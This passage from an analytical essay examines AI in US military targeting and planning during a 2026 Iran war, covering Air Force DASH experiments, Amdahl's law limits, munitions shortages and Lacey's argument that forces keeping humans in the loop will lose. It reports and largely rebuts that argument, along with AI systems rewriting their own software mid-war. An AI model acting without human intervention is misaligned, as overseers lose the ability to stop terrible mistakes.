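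Kane and Chaudhry say that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude described a much smaller role to CBS News. The source said the model mainly sifted through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarised them and picked out relevant information, while people drove the targeting. The two accounts overlap because a summary can affect which site comes first on a list.

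The Pentagon did measure how much AI was used. According to Breaking Defense, Maven's classified usage rose 89% month on month during the campaign, and peak daily use of generative AI rose 4,425%, or about 45-fold, to some 20 billion tokens. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war, so it is unknown how much of this use went into finding targets and how much into routine work such as fuel tables and morning briefings.

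### The Air Force's planning experiments

The evidence on planning is better and comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, software teams built tools for one part of battle management, which means directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Military crews then worked through simulated problems with and without the tools. The Air Force held three DASH experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 and a combined one, MASH, in May 2026.

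The table gives the main results. The DASH-1 results come from an Air Force release that Breaking Defense reported, and the DASH-2 times come from a general's remarks in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The rest come from two Air Force articles by Henley: *Human-machine teaming in battle management* for DASH-3 and *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* for MASH.

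| Experiment | Job | People alone | With AI | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Find responses to a problem | Baseline | Twice as many problems handled, three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors on par with human ones |
| DASH-2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accounts differ |
| DASH-3 | Draft full courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
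| MASH | All three jobs in sequence | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time | No figure given |

DASH-2 produced the most striking number. Breaking Defense calculated that AI had made 1.25 plans a second while people made one every 320 seconds, so the software was

1.25 × 320 = 400

times as fast. That ratio counts plans. A commander waiting for the whole set would notice a different one, 16 minutes against 8 seconds, which is 120 to 1. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster, as Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports. One experiment has therefore yielded speed-ups of 16, 120 and 400. They may time different stretches of the work, and anyone who quotes one of them should say which stretch it covers.

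The accounts of accuracy conflict too. Major General Robert Claude said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that the software might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software's accuracy was on par with people's. It adds that, in one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

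Both could be true, because people also make invalid plans, but the software made far more plans than people did. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the solutions to each problem would be invalid. These would be hard to spot. For example, a plan that sends an infrared weapon into cloud looks sensible to anyone who hasn't checked the forecast. The teams had only two weeks to build their tools, and Claude expected the error rate to fall with more time.

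### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

In the DASH-3 experiment, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of them were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

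The comparison favoured the software in several ways, most of which Ohlund volunteered in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress, which does not affect software. Most of the participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had about 20 pages of documents to absorb beforehand, including spreadsheets of missile statistics, and they forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure.

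The software received the same documents, but the company behind the 97% tool had prepared them first. Its developers had put all the data in a consistent format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into something their program could use. The times of 19 minutes and one minute don't include this work, which somebody would have to repeat in a war whenever the information changed.

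Then there is the matter of comparing the best of six companies' tools with people in general. Some of the winner's lead could be luck. Suppose that all six tools are equally good, that each produces a viable plan 90% of the time, and that each is scored on 30 plans. The chance that a given tool gets at least 29 right, which is about 97%, is 18%. The chance that at least one of the six does so is

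1 − 0.82⁶ ≈ 0.70.

In this invented case, the best score would probably be 97% or higher, even though no tool was truly better than 90%. Luck on this scale could not explain the gap with 48%. Looking at the best tool makes sense because the Air Force would buy that one, not an average one. But a fair test would score it again on new problems and compare it with the best human crew.

According to Henley, the DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as an airfield closure. General Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH-2 involved cloud, so the 97% figure does not show that the tools had learned to avoid that kind of mistake.

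The published times don't quite agree either. Ohlund called the recommendations "up to 90 percent faster". A 90% cut from 19 minutes leaves 1.9 minutes, while getting below one minute requires a cut of about 95%. The difference hardly matters in practice, but it suggests that the figures come from different averages. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said some outputs were "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point.

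The result still matters because officers in a real war face problems outside their training, with too many documents and too little time. DASH-3 shows that a well-prepared program can help a great deal in that situation, but not that it would beat an experienced crew on a familiar job. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan.

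### When one tool feeds the next

MASH tested three of those steps together. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, a second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for doing it, and a third added whatever else the plan needed along the way. Different companies supplied the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Testing the steps together is closer to real work than testing one alone, because a fast planner is of little use if its input arrives in the wrong form.

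The only speed figure comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia. Sochia said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time, or roughly one every ten minutes. The week's gap makes the comparison less reliable, because the team had practised in the meantime and developers sitting behind them had changed the software in response to their comments.

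Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that early trends showed significant acceleration but that the data analysis was "ongoing".

The 400-fold figure covers only the time a program took to generate options. Sochia's estimate of five or six times is for a team completing a whole tasking, including reading the options and choosing among them. Even if that estimate is rough, the gap suggests that the speed-up shrinks as a measurement includes more of the human work.

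### A third off mission analysis

Thunderforge, Scale AI's planning project, is a test of general-purpose models. Defense One (2025) reports that it is meant for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. In its widely advertised result, planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster. Mission analysis is an early stage of planning, in which a staff reads its orders and works out what they require, what they forbid and what the staff still needs to know.

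The fullest public description of the 36% result is second-hand, in *Media Monitor* (2026), a short news summary of material in Breaking Defense. It attributes the result to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", which it does not name, and says that the quality of the work equalled or exceeded that of control groups. Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* gives the 36% figure without a source. The test report does not seem to be public, so the number of teams, the task and the scoring method are unknown.

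The 36% figure is more credible because there were control groups and because it is modest. However, Scale AI's advertisement for its e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, overstates the result by offering to compress "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". The figure covers only mission analysis, which is one part of planning. If a plan takes 100 hours and mission analysis accounts for 25 of them, cutting mission analysis by 36% saves nine hours, or 9% of the total.

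Other trials of language models in planning are less controlled. Small Wars Journal describes one in which 14 students analysed a mission largely by hand while two others used AI agents they had built on a Palantir platform. The article presents the findings as a blueprint for faster mission analysis. But people who build their own AI agents are not typical staff officers, and the trial did not separate the effect of their skill from that of the software.

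When an Army brigade staff received its division's order, it used an AI tool to extract the tasks, constraints and deadlines, and officers checked the output. Within an hour, the staff had sent its battalions a complete warning order, the early notice that lets subordinate units start preparing. According to the account in Modern War Institute, this was faster than the usual brigade standard, and AI helped most with work that involved a lot of clerical labour and little conceptual judgement. Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model in several planning exercises, but War on the Rocks reported that group dynamics or expertise sometimes sidelined it.

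The largest speed-up is at US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo. During the Iran war, a tool built in Maven gave its commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds. The command's chief data and AI officer told Vincent that the job used to take four to five people-hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). By the official's estimate, the tool is about 1,000 times as fast. This fits Cooper's remark, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds.

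For the staff, though, this saves half a day of one person's work. The commander gets a more current summary, which may lead to a better decision about which airfield to use, but cargo aircraft don't fly any faster. About half of the roughly 33 tools that Transportation Command's specialists built in the first two weeks remained in use.

### How much credit goes to general models

Some of the gain in targeting came from neither narrow nor general AI but from putting information in one place. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, Stanley says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Cukor's 97-to-3 split between collecting data and analysing it allows a rough calculation. Take a job of 100 hours, and suppose that a shared map cuts the collecting by nine-tenths while the analysis takes as long as before. The job now takes

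9.7 + 3 = 12.7 hours,

so it goes almost eight times as fast before any model has interpreted anything. On these numbers, much of the tenfold rise that Manson's official credits to computer vision could have come from the shared map. Cukor's percentages were a remark and not a measurement, and software that finds vehicles in video also does some of the collecting, so there is no clean way to divide the credit.

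Today's language models contributed little or nothing to the 18th Airborne result. Probasco's account of the 20-person cell appeared in August 2024 and describes a version of Maven that relied on computer vision and digital workflow tools. According to CSIS, Palantir first announced that it was bringing Claude, Maven's first language model, to classified networks that November.

Manson's official credits language models with a large share of the increase in targeting capacity. By that account, computer vision multiplied capacity by ten, adding about 900 targets a day, and language models multiplied it by five, adding 4,000. Yet the first day of the Iran war saw only a little over 1,000 strikes, and the average was about 340 a day. Computer vision had supposedly made 1,000 a day possible already, so the strike totals would look much the same if language models had added nothing to capacity.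 The language models may still have made the staff's work easier or improved the choice of targets.

The DASH experiments can't settle the question either, because they used a mixture of tools. In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026), Ohlund mentions large language models and agents, while another officer on the programme talks of machine learning and "solid coding and programming". Conventional ranking software can match weapons to targets, and 300 solutions to a problem in an hour looks more like the output of a search program than of a chatbot. The Air Force has not said which approach the 97% tool used.

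General models most clearly save time in reading and drafting, which narrow systems could not do well. The Thunderforge test, which comes closest to a controlled measurement of this, found that teams worked "36% faster". If that means they took 36% less time, they worked about 1.6 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.64). If it means they did 36% more work in an hour, they worked about 1.4 times as fast. Individual tasks such as the daily summary sped up far more, but they take up only part of a headquarters' day.

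The evidence up to December 2026 therefore indicates that most of the demonstrated gain in targeting came from computer vision and connected data, and that general models produced a gain of about half in one stage of planning. The fivefold increase in targeting remains possible, but it rests on one official's statement. The DASH tools were each built in a few weeks in 2025, and general models have improved a good deal since then, so a test held now might well show that they contribute more.

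## Which steps still set the pace

Drafting plans 400 times as fast speeds up a military operation by far less than that, because drafting was only a small part of the total time. Computer designers have used a formula for this problem, Amdahl's law, since the 1960s, and it also applies to a headquarters.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that computer makers should improve single processors instead of joining many together. Some parts of a program have to run one after another, and extra processors can't speed those up. The rule that grew out of this argument, Amdahl's law, covers any sequence of steps. If a share *f* of the total time goes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole sequence goes faster by a factor of

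1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

The term 1 − f is the unimproved share of the time, and it limits the overall speedup. In *Retrospective on Amdahl’s Law in the Multicore Era*, Hill and Marty (2017) give the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function took no time, the program would run only four times as fast.

Now take a planning cycle of 120 minutes, with assumed durations. The staff spend 84 minutes reading reports, working out what their orders require and checking fuel and weapons. They spend 16 minutes drafting courses of action, and senior officers spend 20 minutes reviewing the result. A narrow planning tool then cuts the drafting from 16 minutes to 8 seconds. Drafting is 120 times as fast, but it was only 13% of the work, so the whole cycle speeds up by

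1 / (0.867 + 0.133/120) ≈ 1.15.

The staff finish in 104 minutes. A perfect tool that took no time at all would save them another eight seconds.

A general-purpose model can also take over much of the other analysis. If it cuts the 100 minutes of reading, checking and drafting to one minute, the cycle takes 21 minutes and is about 5.7 times as fast. The review still takes 20 minutes, but its share of the cycle rises from 17% to 95%.

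Combining the two kinds of AI changes military decisions mainly by making human review the slowest step. A narrow tool speeds up one step and a general model speeds up the steps between tools, but the person who checks the result takes as long as before. Faster software then hardly helps. Halving the model's one minute saves 30 seconds, while halving the 20-minute review saves ten minutes, so a commander who wants more speed will look at shortening the review. According to a 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, human delays will "tend to severely degrade" the performance of systems that combine people and AI.

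Most current tools are still at the earlier stage. DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force's model of command and control breaks the work into 52 decisions, and that each DASH experiment dealt with one part of it.

Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen one after another, which is only partly true of a headquarters. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI agents that design computer hardware, points out that a faster program may save no time if its output already had to wait for a review. Waiting can also limit the gain from faster planning at an airfield. Suppose ground crews need 90 minutes to fuel and arm the aircraft, and can start when the planners do. If planning takes 21 minutes instead of 120, the aircraft can leave after 90 minutes instead of 120. Planning is 5.7 times as fast, but the whole process is only 1.3 times as fast.

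The law also assumes that the amount of work stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which treats human thinking as the part that AI agents can't speed up, contrasts the law with computer scientist John Gustafson's rule that people can use extra capacity to do more work in the same time. A headquarters might compare ten plans instead of three. But if reviewing three plans took 20 minutes, reviewing ten would take about 67, and the cycle would be less than twice as fast as it was before the staff had any AI.

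### Getting to the target

After a planning cycle produces an order, someone has to carry it out. The Tomahawk, a cruise missile that American ships and submarines fire at land targets, has a range of roughly 1,000 miles (John, 2026, *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran*). At an assumed 550 miles an hour, a shot at full range takes about 109 minutes. Adding that flight time to the planning cycle reduces the speedup from 5.7 times to about 1.8 times.

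The target can leave during the delay. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* recounts that in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off, and a launcher could be miles away by the time American radar had located it. But a shorter delay doesn't always help. Some years before the September 2001 attacks, the United States fired Tomahawks at an Afghan camp that it expected Osama bin Laden to visit. According to CNA's *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war*, bin Laden had already changed plans when the missiles left their ships, so even an instant strike would have missed him.

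Armed drones solved much of the Scud problem by carrying the weapon to the area before the target appeared. In November 2002 the CIA used a drone to kill al-Qaeda's leader in Yemen. When a drone is already circling overhead with a missile, the decision to fire takes up most of the remaining time, so speeding it up becomes far more valuable.

American forces have used a version of this method in Iran. Surveillance drones watch for crews coming out of bunkers and alert nearby ships or planes, which try to fire before the Iranians can launch. The method needs aircraft over every suspected site, day and night, in a large and mountainous country. President Trump said in late March that 90% of Iran's missiles and launchers were gone (Price, 2026, *As officials again say Iran war could soon end*). But US intelligence assessed at around that time that Iran still had up to half its launchers (UNIAN,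 April, *У США закінчуються цілі для ударів в Ірані*). UNIAN attributed the launchers' survival to underground bases, mobility and dispersal.

### Missiles, ships and spare parts

The United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks at Iran in under six weeks, or about 26 a day. It receives roughly 15 new ones a month, according to Winkie (2026), *Iran war heats up while US weapon stocks remain depleted*. An average day of the campaign therefore used up about seven weeks of deliveries.

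Ships can run out of missiles much sooner than the national stockpile does. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimates that a destroyer or cruiser typically carries between 10 and 61 Tomahawks. These ships can't yet reload at sea, so they have to return to port. At one missile per target, a group of ships with 150 Tomahawks would run out in 15 days if the staff found 10 suitable targets a day, or in three days if better software helped them find 50. Hitting 150 targets in three days may well be worth more than hitting them in 15, because the enemy has less time to move or repair things. But the staff would then have to wait for the ships to return to port and reload.

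In Iran, shortages limited attacks on ground targets less than these figures suggest. Once US forces had destroyed much of Iran's air defences, aircraft could fly closer and drop bombs that cost less than $100,000 each, including guidance kits, instead of firing $2.6 million cruise missiles with the same explosive power. CSIS judged that the United States had enough munitions to continue this war under any plausible scenario. It was more worried about a war with China, where strong air defences would make the cheap bombs much harder to use.

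Interceptors are a tighter limit because nothing else can reliably stop a ballistic missile. CSIS estimated that by July the United States had used about 65% of its Patriot interceptors and had fewer than 1,000 left, according to Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles* (2026). The stock of THAAD interceptors, which work at higher altitudes, had fallen by about 38%. These estimates are rough because the real inventories are secret. In the spring, CSIS had put the THAAD loss at half or more.

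Replacing the missiles takes years. Park writes in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that Tomahawks from the 2027 budget should start arriving in March 2030, and that the stock should recover by the end of that year. Park concludes that the problem "isn't money; it's time". But John Ferrari, a retired Army general, told Winkie in July that Congress had not yet appropriated anything to replace the missiles used in the war. John reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found in November that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production to what the forces need. AI could help write such a plan, and might have predicted the shortage, but the factories would still need workers, tooling and parts.

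Broken equipment causes similar delays. Maintainers can't repair some corrosion on the F-35 fighter without the contractor because they lack the technical data, according to The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster*, and the Pentagon aims to have 80% of the fleet able to fly missions by 2030. A language model can't speed up repairs by reading manuals that the Pentagon doesn't have. Radars are even harder to replace. The United States has received only 13 of the type that THAAD depends on, and CSIS thinks the war may have damaged or destroyed several.

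### Communications under attack

All the planning times above assume that data gets through. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* that Iran hit radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at American bases in five Gulf states. China would probably do much more. Jensen and Strohmeyer write in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* that China's strategy is to disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, electronic attacks and long-range strikes.

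In an invented example, sending a set of drone images takes two minutes over a clear link. Jamming cuts the link to a twentieth of its capacity, so the same images take 40 minutes. The 21-minute planning cycle grows to 61 minutes, and the staff spend two-thirds of that time waiting for the images. They may also lose the language model if it runs in a distant data centre.

Jensen and Strohmeyer see this as a reason to use more AI, because a large central headquarters is easy to find and hit, while a small staff with AI agents can keep moving. They say AI cuts decision timelines from days to minutes. The Pentagon's AI office funded their work, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells planning agents. Still, they want hardened networks and officers who can take over when the software fails. A staff that depends on AI for its speed would need both.

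### Permission

Legal review, bureaucracy and political oversight also slow a force down. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) describes them as natural limits on violence, because people exercise judgement at several stages between having a weapon and firing it. An engineer looking for the slowest step would want to remove these delays. Some are probably waste, but others give a government time to change its mind.

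In July 2026, Trump suspended US strikes on Iran instead of ordering a much larger attack he had been considering on military, energy and nuclear sites. Large-scale fighting had stopped in April but resumed in July, and American forces had struck for 13 nights in a row. According to Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets*, Vice President JD Vance opposed widening the war, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that interceptors were running low. Omani officials had also just arrived in Tehran for talks on reopening the Strait of Hormuz. The decision depended on stocks, politics and diplomacy, which a faster targeting cell would not have changed.

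Other governments can also cause delays. CSIS notes that ships can move into position to fire Tomahawks without another country's consent. The Army's new Precision Strike Missile, however, needs a launch site on friendly territory within range, so an ally has to agree before even the best plan can be carried out.

### Cyber operations, missile defence and land war

The value of faster planning depends heavily on what comes after it. The table adds three different actions to the cycle that AI has cut from 120 minutes to 21. All the durations are assumptions.

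| Action after planning | Time for the action | Total before AI | Total with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation, with access already in place | 1 minute | 121 minutes | 22 minutes | 5.5 times |
| Tomahawk strike at 1,000 miles | 109 minutes | 229 minutes | 130 minutes | 1.8 times |
| Brigade drives 150 km at 20 km/h | 450 minutes | 570 minutes | 471 minutes | 1.2 times |

In land war, even the last row is too optimistic. The brigade also needs fuel, bridges and ammunition, and a months-long offensive can go no faster than its supplies. The US Army ordered a new plant for 155-millimetre artillery shells in late 2022. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Army's head of acquisition said the plant was now planned to have two production lines instead of three, and to make only 20,000 units a month.

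Cyber operations come closest to the full gain in speed, because the weapon is software and nothing has to travel. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* describes a hypothetical attacker whose AI finds a flaw and builds an attack on it within minutes, while the defender sends the proposed repair to a person for approval. If the defender's AI writes the repair in two minutes and the approval takes four hours, the approval accounts for 99% of the delay. Removing it would be risky, since a bad repair can shut down the network it was meant to protect.

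The US Army has chosen to keep human review in cyber defense, even though it slows the field with the fewest physical delays. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that Army Cyber Command has designed a team of AI agents for defending networks and has begun letting agents work inside the Army's own network. People check each agent's work and retrain it before it moves on to the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, expects to loosen the restrictions gradually as the agents learn.

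Missile defence is different because the enemy sets the deadline. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* distinguishes inherent from induced scarcity of time. A battery under attack faces inherent scarcity. A staff planning to bomb a factory can take as long as it likes, so if its officers feel rushed, their own side has probably induced the rush.

A few minutes matter a great deal to the battery. Suppose that a missile will land six minutes after detection, and that an interceptor takes two minutes to reach it. If the crew need three minutes to decide, they have time for one attempt and would be wise to launch two interceptors together. If software lets them decide in ten seconds, they can launch one, see whether it hits, and launch another only if it misses. With an 80% chance of a hit each time, and independent failures, either method stops the missile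 96% of the time. The slow crew use two interceptors per missile, while the fast crew use an average of

1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

A THAAD battery has 48 interceptors, enough for 24 incoming missiles at the slow crew's rate and 40 at the fast crew's. In this case, deciding faster makes the stock last longer. The gain comes almost entirely from narrow software, because a crew with ten seconds to decide has no use for a model that reads reports and discusses options. Once all 48 have been fired, the battery has to wait for a delivery.

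### Faster decisions and longer lists

The clearest case of speed changing an outcome in the Iran war comes from Air Force Special Operations Command. On the first day, Iranian defences endangered its drones and other aircraft, and warnings from Top Secret intelligence took 20 to 30 minutes to reach a crew. Much of the work was converting the information to a classification low enough for crews to see. A small team built AI tools that made the conversion in two to three seconds, with people on the loop. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the command, said its data indicated that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", according to C4ISRNET's *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026).

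Amdahl's law explains why this worked so well. Moving the warning accounted for nearly the whole delay, and the pilot, already in the air, only had to turn away. The command hasn't published the data, and Conley was praising his own people's work, but the claim is plausible, unlike many larger ones, because the tool speeds up the step that kept the crew waiting.

Speed may also have helped suppress Iran's attacks. CSIS reports that Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, and that its launches had fallen by 90% after a week. Finding launchers quickly could explain some of the drop, but so could the target list planners had prepared before the war, American control of the air, or an Iranian decision to save missiles.

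The effect on the war as a whole is much weaker. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Admiral Cooper says US forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. Trump's announced aims were broader and included destroying Iran's missiles and its missile industry. Price reports that in June Iran was still able to launch missiles at three of its Gulf neighbours.

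Targets became scarce. In April, a Pentagon official told Politico that the military could keep working through a list of less and less valuable targets, UNIAN reported. Another Politico source said the remaining missiles were probably in fortified bunkers. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) reports that in July Cooper urged a halt to the renewed strikes because most of the targets had run out, though he also said the strikes had reduced Iran's ability to attack ships. A staff that hits the most important sites first will reach the unimportant ones sooner if it works faster. Software can then lengthen the list by adding sites that were not worth bombing in March.

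In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". O'Connor reported in late November that Iran was still striking American forces in the region and that few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. The war had by then lasted nine months. Nobody can say how it would have gone without AI, but given the shortage of targets in July, finding them faster probably would not have ended it sooner.

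## What human-level general AI would change in command

The language models in today's headquarters read, summarise and draft for officers, who then decide. A human-level general AI could also make the decisions. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, produced the most systematic study of how this would change war. There is no real case to examine, so the evidence is mostly arguments, historical comparisons and simple models, along with some tests of today's AI agents.

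### The work it could take over

In a headquarters guarding a strait, with an enemy fleet on the far side, separate teams might run the ship detectors, the weapon-ranking software and the jammers. A human-level AI could run all of these at once and also do the work officers do to connect them.

Much of that work is guessing what the enemy intends. Ferries have begun to gather in three enemy ports, for either an exercise or an invasion. Say that the chance of an invasion was 10% beforehand, and that ferries gather before 90% of invasions but only 30% of exercises. Seeing them raises the chance to

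(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 25%.

A general AI could weigh thousands of clues that an attack is coming, from fuel purchases to cancelled leave, and might notice a combination that no analyst would. But the enemy can learn which clues matter. If it gathers ferries before 90% of its exercises as well as 90% of its attacks, seeing ferries doesn't help distinguish the two, and a 10% chance of attack stays at 10% however capable the AI is.

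A general AI could also revise the plan continuously. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* promises millions of simulations and "every option" before the enemy has acted. But a brigade that received a slightly better route every ten minutes would keep changing direction and make little progress, so its commander would need to reject many of the revisions. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that headquarters in the age of AI no longer lack time but do lack the willingness to say no.

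The largest gain may be in coordinating operations across land, sea, air, space and cyber. A cyber operation might blind a coastal radar for twenty minutes. In that time, aircraft have to cross the coast, ships have to fire, and a satellite has to be overhead to record the result. Different headquarters usually control these forces, and RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) notes that such operations strain command models built around a single geographic area. One system that understood all five domains could plan all of these actions together.

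Teams of today's agents do this kind of work poorly. Herding Cats' *The Digital Battle Staff*, an essay on a personal website, describes 180 experiments by Google and MIT researchers in December 2025. On tasks whose steps depend on one another, teams of agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Errors grew 17.2 times as fast when the agents worked without a coordinator, and 4.4 times as fast with one. Models have improved since then, and a human-level AI would by definition coordinate about as well as a good staff. But the experiments suggest that adding agents does not remove the need to improve each one.

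Finally, it could build new tools during the campaign, as well as retrain old ones overnight as a coding agent might. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked US senators to imagine a model that supplies the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand. If the enemy jammed a force's drone navigation, such a model might invent a replacement within hours, but a bad update would reach the whole fleet just as quickly.

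Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, says that AI-enabled command systems already redistribute thinking between people and machines, as well as speeding up the old process. A human-level AI could do all of the thinking, and people disagree sharply about whether it should.

### The claim that human control loses wars

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, August 2026) that in conflicts beyond 2030, any force that keeps humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose.

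In Lacey's scenario, two sides with human-level AI open the war by attacking each other's networks and satellites. Thousands of drone swarms follow, including some drones sent only to be shot down while reporting what hit them. Software agents travel with the swarms and move drones between targets. If a swarm of 10,000 loses 1,000 at the first of its ten targets, an agent reassigns some of the other 9,000. The systems also analyze what worked and rewrite their own software, and by the end of the first day they may fight ten times as well as they did that morning. A commander who pauses the process to check a decision leaves the force idle while the enemy's force keeps improving.

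People would still decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have nearly caused nuclear war before. People would also write the "commander's intent", which today is a short statement of an operation's purpose. Lacey expects it to grow to tens of thousands of pages and calls it "humanity's last order" because the AI would receive no other.

This moves human control to before the war rather than abolishing it. In Scale AI's paper, people also set objectives and limits in advance, but they can step in later. The two approaches differ only in whether anyone may intervene once the fighting has begun. A supervisor who watches and does nothing causes no delay, so banning supervision saves time only when someone would have stepped in, including when the AI is making a terrible mistake.

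In the planning cycle from the previous section, software had already cut the staff's work to one minute, so the ban would save the 20 minutes spent on human review. Removing the review shortens a cyber operation from 22 minutes to two, making it 11 times as fast. It shortens a long-range Tomahawk strike from 130 minutes to 110, making it only about 1.2 times as fast, because the missile still has to fly to its target. Lacey's argument is therefore strong for defending a network or shooting down missiles, but weak for most of what a force does in a campaign.

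Lacey's scenario also has a supply problem. Lacey imagines a few million drones in the first wave and a few million more behind them, and notes that Ukraine builds eight million a year. An opening that used six million would consume nine months of Ukraine's output. After that, each side could fight only with what its factories delivered, which at Ukraine's rate is about 22,000 drones a day. Lacey accepts that both sides may run out before either has won, that the loser may refuse to give up, and that soldiers would then have to fight on the ground. So a force that lost the first exchange because its officers were slow might still win the war.

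Evidence from current wars gives the claim little support. Lacey credits Maven with a fivefold increase in targeting speed and Claude with a further tenfold increase, and says this made 13,000 strikes on Iran possible. Manson's official gave the two figures in reverse. A source also told CBS News that people drove the targeting in that campaign. At most, the campaign shows that a force with people in the loop can strike very quickly.

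### When brainpower is no longer scarce

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six RAND colleagues ask what would still limit a force if AI removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. They conclude that the United States should look for ways to use AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

The case for mass rests on a formula from the First World War, Lanchester's square law, which makes a force's fighting strength its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* gives RAND's example of 300 superb jets, each able to kill nine enemies for every loss, against 950 cheap drones:

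9 × 300² = 810,000, and 1 × 950² = 902,500.

Under the formula, the drones win with about 304 still flying. A larger force benefits in two ways, by firing more weapons and by spreading the enemy's fire over more targets. RAND bases the nine-to-one ratio on combat between Germany's first jet fighter and American propeller planes, and suggests that no side is likely to do much better against a capable opponent.

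AI lets a drone fly without a pilot, so an air force can store it for years like a missile. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s.

The square law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at any enemy aircraft. If the jets could pick off the drones one at a time, strength would rise only in proportion to numbers. The jets would then have 9 × 300 = 2,700 against the drones' 950, and would win easily. Having more drones therefore helps only if something can bring hundreds of them to the right place together. A general AI directing many narrow systems might do this well.

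Deception could improve for similar reasons. In past wars it often depended on a few talented amateurs, such as those who invented the phantom armies before D-Day. RAND proposes "fog of war machines", AI that manages decoys and false radio traffic and moves real troops when no satellite is overhead. If a hundred orchards each hold a launcher and 95 of the launchers are fakes, the enemy has to examine them all or waste missiles.

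According to ScienceBlog, RAND also gives a mathematical reason why the side that is hiding can keep up. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because it applies to exact answers in the hardest cases, and a commander may need only a good guess about an ordinary case. RAND's better reason is that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have.

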